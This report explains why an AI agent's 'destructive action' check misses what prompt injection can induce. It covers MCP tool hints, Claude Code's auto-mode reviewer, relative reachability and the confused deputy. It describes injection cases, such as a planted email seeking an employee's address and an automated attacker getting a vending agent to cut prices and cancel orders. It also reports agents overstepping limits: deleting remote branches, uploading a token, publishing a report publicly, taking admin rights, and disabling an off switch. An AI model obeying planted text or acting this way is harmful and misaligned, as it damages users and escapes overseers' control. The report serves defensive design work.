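# Destructive actions and exploitable actions: why an AI agent's safety check can miss what an attacker uses

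## How AI agents act and how planted text can steer them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that do things like search a mailbox, open a web page, send a message or delete a file, and by reading what they return. Developers often build agents to stop, or to ask a person, before an action that looks destructive, such as wiping a folder. This check helps prevent accidents, but it helps less against outsiders who plant text in the material an agent reads. They can often get what they want through actions the check doesn't treat as destructive, such as opening a link, changing the amount of a payment or sharing a folder.

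### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program called a harness. The harness passes text to the model, checks the model's output, and runs a tool whenever the output has the form of a tool call. A tool call is a request to one program that names an operation and gives the details it needs, called arguments, such as the recipient and message for an email.

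Take an invented office assistant with seven tools.

| Tool | Arguments the model fills in | Asks the user first? |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | which messages | no |
| Search files | search words | no |
| Open link | web address | no |
| Send mail | recipient, text, attachments | no |
| Schedule payment | payee, account, amount, date | no |
| Share folder | folder, person, level of access | no |
| Delete file | which file | yes |

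Its developer has given it one safety rule, to ask before deleting. One morning its busy user types a single request, to deal with the morning's mail. The loop then runs like this.

1. The harness puts together one text from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt, which contains the deletion rule), the descriptions of the seven tools and the user's request. It passes this text to the model.
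2. The model writes a tool call to read the messages that have arrived since last night.
3. The harness checks whether it may run the call. Reading mail needs no approval, so the harness runs it, using the access to the mailbox that the user granted when she set the assistant up.
4. The mail program returns, say, twelve messages, and the harness adds their text to everything the model has read so far.
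5. The model processes the whole text again, now with the messages in it, and writes its next call. A supplier has asked for a copy of a signed contract, so the model searches the files for it, and on the next round it writes a call to send it.
6. This goes on until the model writes an ordinary reply in place of a tool call, perhaps a short account of what it has done.

At step 4, anyone who knows the user's address can send a message that becomes part of the model's input, in the same text as the deletion rule and some way below it.

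### Where permission enters

The developer and user set some of an agent's permissions before the task begins. The developer chooses the tools, and the user chooses which accounts they can reach. In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, a user can start the agent in logged-out mode so that it can't access her accounts. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) recommends this for tasks such as holiday research, where the agent doesn't need to be logged in.

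The remaining checks happen on each call, after the model writes it and before the harness runs it. The harness can run the call, refuse it, pass it to a second model for review, or show the user an approval prompt, which describes the proposed action, and wait for a yes or no. The model can also write a question to the user instead of the call, if instructed to. The office assistant works this way. A stricter developer would have the harness hold back every deletion, whatever the model wrote.

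Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* follows one request from start to finish. A user asks Gemini, Google's assistant, why last month's electric bill came to $389. Gemini looks through old bills in the mailbox, opens the utility company's website and runs scripts over the downloaded statements. It finds that a heat pump has been switching on at about four in the afternoon, when electricity is expensive. Classifiers scan each email and web page before the text reaches the model that plans the next step. Another component inspects commands and file edits before they run, and blocks destructive ones. A third checks actions that would change something on a website or in a connected app, comparing the exact details of each proposed action with the user's original request and the steps so far. Gemini asks for confirmation before taking an action that has consequences in the outside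 world. At the login page, it hands the browser to the user.

Most of the steps in that story go ahead without a question to anybody, and Google intends this: it argues that human oversight only works in practice if the agent does not interrupt people during routine research. Any agent worth having will be like this to some degree. A user who had to approve each opened message might as well read the mail herself. (Google's account describes a design and gives no figures for how often each layer misses something.)

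### Prompt injection

Untrusted content is anything an agent reads that someone other than its user or developer could have written, such as an email, a web page, a shared document, or the output of a tool that fetches any of these. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in untrusted content to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

The idea in this form dates to early 2023, when Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can prompt a model without access to the chat window, by leaving text where the model is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Bing's chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on other systems. Until then, people had assumed that the person typing into the chat window was the one prompting the model.

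*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes an employer that uses a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from his CV. The candidate has added a line to the CV telling the model to rate him the best fit for the post. If the model follows this instruction, the employer gets a misleading summary and the candidate gets more attention than he has earned. The damage is limited to a piece of text, which a person may still read sceptically. If the same model has tools, the planted line can lead it to take an action. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, told a 2026 trade conference that an injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

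The office assistant's user faces indirect prompt injection, which the rest of this report calls "prompt injection". Developers also speak of direct prompt injection, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, but this user isn't trying to do that.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives the developer's rule, the user's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words. Harnesses mark where each part begins and ends, and developers train models to give more weight to the trusted parts; OpenAI calls its research on this Instruction Hierarchy. The training produces only a tendency, which can fail on inputs unlike those in the training. Nothing in the model stops an email's words from influencing its next tool call, and the assistant could not answer the email if they had no influence.

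Lecture slides from UT Austin put prompt injection in the same category as SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. I would be cautious with the comparison, but the remedy for SQL injection clearly shows what defenses against prompt injection lack.

Programmers largely fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation between commands and other text. Fogel likewise concludes that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for the system prompt, the user's query and the content an agent retrieves.

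A second channel would not settle everything either, because a user who asks for help with her mail wants the assistant to act on some of the requests in it. The supplier's request for the contract, for example, is an instruction from an outsider in untrusted content, and the user wants the assistant to follow it. Whether the assistant should follow a request in an email depends on who sent it, whether its claims are true and whether the user would agree, and the assistant can tell little of that from the wording.

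A prompt injection can look like an ordinary work email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting on restructuring. Among routine tasks, such as finishing role descriptions and checking a budget with Finance, it asks for an employee's name and address from the mailbox and claims that the assistant has full authority to submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for anything about a new employee process. That rate applies to one email paired with a request that suited the attack, not to emails in general. OpenAI adds that filters placed in front of an agent do not usually catch attacks this well developed, because doing so requires detecting a lie, often without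 the necessary context. For this email, that context would include whether the meeting took place.

Developers do not claim to have solved the problem. In its account of Gemini, Google says that "no detector catches every injection attempt", so it uses fixed rules, outside the model, to limit which web addresses Gemini may open or send information to. OpenAI said in December 2025 that such attacks may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

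Models have become much harder to fool. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, from TechRepublic, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated attacker and on 3.77% of attempts in the company's indirect tests. But an attacker can send more than one email. If each had an independent 3.77% chance of succeeding, twenty emails would have about a 54% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and real attackers may be better or worse than those in OpenAI's tests, so this calculation only illustrates how repeated attempts can make a low failure rate a substantial risk.

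The choice of model also matters. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results of tests by the safety company Gray Swan. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which are averages over single attempts.

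### What the attacker controls

The attacker is a third party who controls some of the content and nothing else. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes test environments where its automated attacker controls only part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email, or the output of a tool. The stranger who targets the office assistant controls the text of his message, its attachments, and the content its links lead to. He does not control the user's request or the system prompt. He cannot add to the assistant's seven tools, reach an account the user never connected, or press "yes" on an approval prompt.

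An attacker can hope to use the permissions the agent already has. According to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, the agent follows the planted instructions with the user's privileges, and the user never sees the attack.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red, the automated attacker, on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had no authority over prices or orders, but the agent did. The agent's permissions also limited the attack, since $0.50 was the lowest price the system allowed. Unlike most strangers, GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy on which it could rehearse and watch the resulting tool calls.

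It is less clear how often people try this outside tests. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to a significant degree. SC Media cites an April 2026 Google study of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The study found injections ranging from pranks to attempts to steal data, and malicious attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, and the best-known cases are still demonstrations by researchers.

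### The morning's mail

OpenAI advises against broad instructions like the one the office assistant's user gave. Telling an agent to review one's emails and do whatever is needed makes it easier for planted text to mislead the model, because almost any action could pass for part of the task. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to respond to her overnight emails, and it ends up sending her bank statements to the sender of one of them. OpenAI says a narrower request makes the attacker's work harder but doesn't guarantee that no attack will occur.

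Suppose the deletion rule works perfectly. The assistant always asks before deleting a file, no email can change that, and the user reads each question carefully before she answers. Eleven of the twelve messages come from people she knows, and the twelfth comes from a stranger. What can the stranger's email make the assistant do that the deletion rule doesn't cover?

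## What counts as a destructive action

The office assistant's rule covers only the tool that deletes files. A developer whose agent has hundreds of tools, or one tool that can run any command, can't list every dangerous call in advance and needs a general description of which actions to stop. The usual word is "destructive", but people use it loosely for almost anything an agent should ask about first. This mixes up four different properties of an action.

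An action is destructive if it deletes, overwrites or damages something of value. It is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with acceptable effort or expense, whether or not it destroys anything. It is harmful if it leaves the user or someone else worse off than they would have been without it. It is unauthorised if the person entitled to decide hasn't agreed to it.

Five ordinary actions show how far these come apart.

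| Action | Destructive? | Irreversible? | Harmful? | Unauthorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file that has a backup | yes | no | hardly | depends on the request |
| Sending an email | no | yes | depends on the contents | depends on the request |
| Force-pushing to a shared code branch | yes, if colleagues' work is on it | sometimes | often | yes, unless someone asked for it |
| Publishing a password | no | yes | yes | almost always |
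| Deleting a temporary file on request | in form only | yes, but nobody needs the file | no | no |

The first row is correct only if the backup is recent and the agent can't change it. An agent that can write to the backups can permanently destroy the file in two steps, each of which looks recoverable at the time.

Sending an email only adds a message to someone's mailbox, but once the recipient has read it, the sender can't undo that. An email that accepts a supplier's price may also commit the user's company to that price.

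Programmers on a team keep their code in a shared repository, which stores past versions, and work on parallel lines of it called branches. Pushing uploads a programmer's changes and normally adds them to the branch's history. A force-push replaces that history with the programmer's own version, so a colleague's changes can vanish from the shared copy. The colleague may still have them on his own computer, in which case the team loses an afternoon to restoring them. Many programmers routinely force-push to branches that nobody else uses.

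Publishing a password is harmful because the password still works. The user can change it to lock out anyone who tries it later, but that doesn't undo what someone read with it in the meantime. By contrast, a check that looks only at the tool's name will stop to ask about deleting a temporary file, even though the user requested the deletion and loses nothing by it.

Judging each of the four properties also requires different knowledge. You can often tell from a tool's description that it deletes things. Whether a particular deletion is reversible depends on the state of the backups at that moment. Authorisation depends on what the user said, and harm depends on what people want and what happens next. Destructiveness is therefore the easiest of the four to write a check for in advance, which probably explains why so many checks start with it.

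### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which programs called servers offer tools to AI agents. The software on the agent's side is called the client. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

| Hint | Meaning of "true" | Value to assume if the server gives none | What a client might do when it is true |
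|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool changes nothing | false | skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | the tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | true | show a warning before running it |
| idempotentHint | repeating the same call has no further effect | false | retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties | true | check its output for untrusted content and note that it crosses a trust boundary |

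A client that follows the defaults assumes that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The idempotence hint, which marks whether a call is safe to repeat, matters for a payment tool, for example. If the connection drops after the bank has accepted the payment, a client that tries again may pay twice.

Clients most often use the hints to decide when to ask the user. In the blog's example, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent picks a tool that deletes them, and the client lists the files in a dialog before any are deleted. This is a good check for that situation, but it depends on a narrow meaning of "destructive", which Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* contrasts with "only additive updates".

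By that definition, an honest developer could mark only one of the office assistant's seven tools as destructive. Sending mail adds a message, scheduling a payment adds an entry to the payment list, and sharing a folder with someone new adds a name to the list of people who may open it. "Share folder" is a borderline case, because lowering a person's access would overwrite an entry. Reading mail, searching files and opening a link would probably count as read-only, so a client could run them without asking. The labels would be accurate and would reproduce the assistant's original rule almost exactly.

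The specification treats all of this as hints because the person who writes the server also writes its labels, and nothing in the protocol verifies them. A tool can be labeled read-only even if it deletes files. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers altogether. As a compromise, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a part of the specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to rely on their labels. Someone who installs a stranger's server from the internet has much less reason to, but most clients treat any installed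 server as trusted.

Some hints are useful even when they come from an untrusted server. If a client acts on a hint that a tool is destructive and the hint is wrong, it only asks the user one needless question. But it can't safely act on a hint that a tool is read-only, because it would then skip the question.

Even accurate labels are limited, because each one applies to a tool and stays the same for every call. A tool for writing files has the same label whether it creates a shopping list or erases the company's accounting records. The blog adds that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can do in the same session, so searching a mailbox is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. The specification also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks of private data, but none of the four hints marks tools that handle such data. GitHub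 and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for labels that would.

Many servers also ship without hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A developer who needs to guarantee that a tool can't send data out has to use network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

### The wording of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is a programming agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In its auto mode, a separate model reviews tool calls and allows or blocks them before they run, replacing most approval prompts. This reviewer judges each call individually, so it can consider facts that a label on a tool can't contain.

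Anthropic's description of what the reviewer should stop has changed. At launch, *Auto mode for Claude Code* listed mass file deletion, exfiltration of sensitive data (sending it to someone who shouldn't have it) and malicious code execution as examples of "potentially destructive actions". Under MCP's definition, exfiltration isn't destructive. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the reviewer targets actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". This is clearer, because a call needs to meet only one of the three conditions. Uploading a secret to a public site meets the third, even though it destroys nothing.

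The third condition requires a boundary between inside and outside. MCP's openWorldHint needs one too, but "external" might mean beyond the company's network or beyond the user's own machine. The hint also applies to a whole tool, so a mail tool is open-world whether the message goes to a colleague or to a stranger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's reviewer starts by trusting only the repository the user is working in. Users can add their company's storage, code hosting and internal services. The reviewer can then check where each call would send data. It now checks whether a push goes to a public, private or trusted destination, because the same upload can be routine in one repository and a leak in another.

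Before the agent runs a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, the reviewer receives the repository's current status, which shows whether there are any changes to lose. Edits to files inside the project skip the reviewer because the user can inspect them through version control. Anthropic relies on the user being able to see and undo these edits, so it lets the agent overwrite text freely.

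The reviewer has more than twenty default rules about what to block, which fall into four groups. The first covers irreversible loss and sending internal data to outsiders. The second covers weakening a system's security, for example by switching off its logs. The third covers crossing trust boundaries, for example by searching for passwords the agent wasn't given. The fourth covers bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Most of these examples delete nothing, so the rules cover much more than what people usually mean by "destructive".

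The reviewer judges separately whether the user has authorised an action. Anthropic instructs it that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion and that "can we fix this?" is a question. The reviewer should never approve some actions, such as data exfiltration, even if the user agrees to them. A user who still wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve the removal of critical folders in any mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks.

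Anthropic also separated harm from authorisation when it used a model to grade real Claude Code sessions. One scale from 0 to 10 measured how severe the harm was, and another measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file is an example of a 0, and deleting rows from a business's live database is an example of a 7. Leaking a company's entire source code is an example of a 10, even though it doesn't delete any of the code.

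### A formal definition: relative reachability

Some researchers have tried to define unwanted damage without a list of rules. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If an agent is rewarded for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands in the way, it will walk through the vase, because the reward doesn't penalize breaking it. Banning all irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, since it can't unbreak the eggs.

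Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, scaled by a constant β, from the reward at each step. With a suitable β, the large reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty for broken eggs, but the small gain from a shortcut doesn't outweigh the penalty for a broken vase.

The penalty compares the current state of the world, x, with a baseline state, b, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Write R(x → s) for the reachability of a state s from x. It is 1 if the agent can certainly bring about s, however long that takes, and 0 if it never can. With N possible states, the relative reachability penalty is

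D = (1/N) × the sum, over all states s, of max(R(b → s) − R(x → s), 0).

The measure is the average loss of reachability across all possible states, compared with the baseline, where a state that has become more reachable counts as zero.

Suppose a folder holds two files, A and B, and the agent can delete files but can't restore them. The folder has four possible states, and if the agent does nothing, it can still bring about all of them. Now suppose the agent deletes B.

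| State | Reachability if the agent does nothing | Reachability after it deletes B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| both files exist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| only A exists | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| only B exists | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither exists | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 2, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent deletes A as well, only the empty folder remains reachable and the penalty rises to 0.75. If the agent can restore any file from a backup, all four states stay reachable and the penalty is 0. A variant of the measure also accounts for delay by multiplying reachability by a factor below 1 for each step the agent needs. With a factor of 0.9 and a restoration that takes one step per file, the penalty for deleting B is 0.0475 with a backup and 0.475 without one.

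A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent loses one file or two, so an agent that has to lose one has no incentive to save the other. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent had to push a box out of its way and could never fully restore the original arrangement. Under the simpler measure, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it could no longer be moved. Under relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box movable.

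Suppose the agent sends the user's password to an outsider. If the state records only which files exist, the state after the leak is identical to the baseline. Every difference in the formula is then zero, and so is the penalty.

Suppose instead that the state also records whether an outsider knows the password, which makes eight possible states. An agent that has done nothing can still reach all eight. After the leak, it can reach only the four in which the outsider knows the password, assuming it can't make him forget. The penalty is 4/8, or 0.5, the same as for deleting B in the enlarged example. The formula is the same as before, so the different result comes from which facts the designer included in the state. A designer thinking about lost files would have no particular reason to include what strangers know.

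Even the larger state can be incomplete. If it records only whether the outsider has a working password, an agent that can change the password can fully restore the earlier state. The penalty then drops back to zero, although the outsider may have read the whole mailbox before the change. The equal scores for a deleted file and a leaked password are also arbitrary, since most people would mind one more than the other. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most, perhaps learned from human feedback.

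Because gains count as zero, an agent incurs no penalty for giving itself administrator rights, which let it reach more states than before. One of the experiments suggests the same weakness. The agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise have ended the task early. With doing nothing as the baseline, it disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, and didn't when the penalty covered every change. But penalising every change also makes it harder for an agent to improve anything.

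The choice of baseline also causes problems. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an agent collected its reward for rescuing a vase and then put the vase back where it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoided both problems, but it fails in other cases. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

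The exact calculation also takes too much computation for anything more complex than a grid world. It is useful here mainly because it makes the assumptions explicit. Relative reachability measures lost options, which is close to irreversibility, but it doesn't measure harm or authorisation, so other parts of the design have to cover those. It would also penalise sending an email that the user wanted sent, if the state included what the recipient knows.

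### Accidents without an attacker

In these grid worlds, the agent breaks the vase because its designer forgot to mention it, and nobody is trying to get the vase broken. Most work on destructive actions is about this kind of problem, in which an agent damages something while trying to do its task.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of such behaviour by its own agents. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are copies of code held on a shared server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token, which works much like a password, to an internal computing cluster. A third attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database. In a published case similar to the first, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued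 a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in a way the user didn't intend. All three were therefore unauthorised, but only the deletion of branches was plainly destructive. A migration can destroy data, depending on what it changes, and the token upload destroyed nothing. So even in a log of accidents, "destructive" doesn't describe everything the company wanted to prevent.

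Three later incidents, which auto mode blocked inside the company, are similarly mixed. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In another session, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The first incident would have destroyed a lot of work, while the second would have made a report public and the third would have added permissions.

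Sometimes the user authorises a deletion but the agent gets the target wrong. When one user told an agent to "cancel my job", it searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the closest name, which might have belonged to someone else. The reviewer can also misjudge what the user authorised. In Anthropic's test, it missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

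Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake about how far the effects reach, prompt injection, and a model that pursues its own goals. It tuned the reviewer for the first two because internal testing had supplied specific examples of them. The reviewer can still block an action that an attacker caused if the action breaks a rule.

Focusing on destruction makes some sense for accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong branch causes a loss by itself. An agent that leaves a token in the wrong place usually causes a loss only if someone finds and uses it, and on an internal cluster there may be nobody who would. If an agent overpays a supplier, the supplier may be honest and return the difference. Many mistakes that destroy nothing therefore do little harm as long as nobody is trying to profit from them. This no longer holds when an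 outsider can choose where the token goes or who receives the payment.

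## What an attacker can induce, and why the two sets differ

The office assistant can use six of its seven tools without asking the user. If the stranger's email steers the model, it can therefore get the assistant to open a link, send a message, schedule a payment or share a folder. Most calls to these tools are useful, though, and the user may want even a call that an outsider caused. Whether a call harms her depends on its details, so it makes more sense to classify individual actions than whole tools. An action here means one tool call with specific arguments at a particular moment. Paying a $400 bill on Tuesday and paying it again on Wednesday are two actions, and only the second is harmful.

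### Four sets of actions

Let A be the set of all actions that the agent's permissions allow. Three smaller sets lie inside it.

- R contains the inducible actions, which some planted input can lead the agent to take.
- H contains the actions that harm the user.
- F contains the actions that the destructive-action check stops, whether it refuses them or asks someone first.

The missed harmful actions are

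(R ∩ H) \ F,

where ∩ keeps what two sets have in common and \ removes the members of the set that follows it.

| Where the action lies | Example from the office assistant | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| in R, H and F | a stranger's email leads it to propose deleting the contracts folder | the user sees the question and says no |
| in R and H, but not in F | a stranger's email leads it to put his account number on the supplier's payment | the money goes to the stranger |
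| in H only | before it has read any mail, it misunderstands the user and schedules a payment twice | the user pays twice by accident |
| in F, but not in H | the user tells it to delete a temporary file | the user answers a needless question |
| in R only | the supplier's email leads it to open a page with the delivery date | the user gets the date she wanted |

R has no sharp boundary, because the same planted text can work on one occasion and fail on the next. A fuller description would give each action a number, r(a), the highest chance that the agent takes that action across all the texts the attacker could plant. R then contains every action with r(a) above zero. An action with a one-in-a-million chance is formally in R, but few people would redesign an agent to prevent it.

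### False alarms

A developer can shrink the set of missed harmful actions by making F bigger, but this also enlarges F \ H, which contains the false alarms. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that a ban on deleting files prevents both an attacker from destroying data and the agent from doing the cleanup that the user asked for.

Anthropic measured this trade-off in Claude Code's two-stage reviewer. A fast filter flags suspicious calls, then a slower stage reasons about them and releases those it finds harmless. The fast filter alone would have stopped 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to the 17% mentioned earlier.

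Anthropic accepted the extra misses because the reviewer lets through most of the harmless calls that the fast filter would stop. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 calls are harmful. The fast filter alone would catch about 9 of them and stop about 850 harmless calls, so only about 1% of its stops would be justified. With both stages, the system would catch about 8 and stop about 40 harmless calls, so about 17% of its stops would be justified.

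The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent learns that the reviewer blocked the call and usually finds another way, so the false alarm adds one retry. If a person has to answer a prompt, false alarms also weaken the check. In a study that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. (They worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects.) Adding many harmless actions to F can therefore make the check stop fewer harmful ones.

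### Sources and sinks

To induce a harmful action that the safety check misses, an attacker has to get text into the agent, and the agent has to have a tool that can do damage. OpenAI calls these two conditions a source and a sink, terms from conventional security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

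The office assistant has three sources: reading mail, which can come from anyone, opening a link to a web page, and searching files, some of which may have come from outside. It has five sinks: opening a link, sending mail, scheduling a payment, sharing a folder and deleting a file. Opening a link is both a source and a sink, because the page can bring planted text in and the request for the page can carry information out.

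Any source can lead to any sink, which makes fifteen combinations. The rule about asking before a deletion covers only the three that end in a deleted file, and leaves the other twelve open to an attacker however well it works. The count doesn't measure how likely each combination is, but it shows a developer where to look. A developer could break a path by keeping the agent from reading anything from outside, so that a stranger has no way to steer it, or by removing its sinks, so that a stranger who steers it can't do much.

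### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it let the compiler write to files in the compiler's directory, where the statistics file was.

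The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because customers have good reasons to put output there. It can't refuse to write in its own directory either, since somebody with legitimate access might want output in it. Banning the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to add each new one to the ban. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose.

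The same can happen to the office assistant. A rule about deletions may be adequate while the assistant can only read, search and delete, but that rule is no longer adequate once the user connects her bank account.

Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which it was using. His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it, so a customer could direct the compiler only to files the customer was already allowed to change.

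*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition with four conditions. A user U lacks some privilege, a deputy D has it, U sends D a request, and D uses the privilege as a result. If U is the stranger and D is the office assistant, an email that leads to a payment meets all four.

But the supplier's request for a copy of the contract meets them too. The supplier can't open the user's files, but the assistant can, and it sends the contract because the supplier asked. The user is glad that it does. The definition therefore covers actions that an outsider can bring about with someone else's authority, which is close to R, but it doesn't determine whether those actions are also in H. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds the missing element by describing the agent's authority as legitimate and this use of it as unintended.

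Intention also makes the problem harder for agents than it was for the compiler. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), it was unclear in older cases which party the deputy was serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the user meant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as a bypass of authorisation, in which the attacker starts an action and the agent carries it out with the user's authority. The assistant has the same access to the bank whether it is following the user's request or the stranger's, so checking whose permission it is using doesn't show whose request it is following.

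Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). David C advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This means assuming that R is the whole of A, so that every harmful action the check doesn't stop counts as missed. The assumption is too pessimistic for a well-trained model, which refuses most planted requests, but it lets designers work without estimating r(a).

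### The argument and what would defeat it

The reasons for expecting a gap between F and R ∩ H form an argument with four premises.

1. The check classifies an action by what is visible when the agent proposes it.
2. Harm also depends on who receives the result, where the arguments came from, and what happens before and afterwards.
3. An attacker can choose among the inducible actions.
4. There is at least one harmful, inducible action that the check doesn't stop.

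Therefore planted text can cause harm without the check ever applying.

Premise 4 is almost the same as the conclusion. The claims about visibility and context are reasons to expect premise 4 to hold for an agent that nobody has inspected, and the attacker's freedom to choose explains why even a narrow gap can matter. There is a good objection to each premise.

**What the check examines.** *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and of Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. By default, all three limit which tools or operations an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call against a policy and blocks calls that violate it. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain ran a call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's.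 The tool existed and the account number was in the right format, but checking the format doesn't show who owns the account.

A capable model can use context to judge an action, but it may not be given all of it. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it can block an upload of secret keys to an outside address without seeing the planted instructions that prompted it. Anthropic withholds tool results from the reviewer because planted text would arrive in them. As a result, if the agent uses a job number that the user never mentioned, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent found it in a query or made it up.

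A reviewer with the same restriction would have trouble with the office assistant's payments. It would see that the user asked the assistant to pay a supplier's bill and that the assistant proposed a payment to some account, but not that the account number came from a stranger's email. Showing the reviewer the email would supply that fact but also expose the reviewer to the stranger's text. The objection defeats the premise if the reviewer receives every fact that the harm depends on, in a form that the attacker can't write or alter.

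Siu and colleagues treat security as a relation between an action and its context. In their example, an agent deletes the file with ID 13. The call can be identical whether the user asked for a cleanup or an outsider planted the instruction. To tell these cases apart, a check has to establish whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user authorised, whether the action serves that goal, whether the instruction came from someone entitled to give it, and whether information stays within permitted limits.

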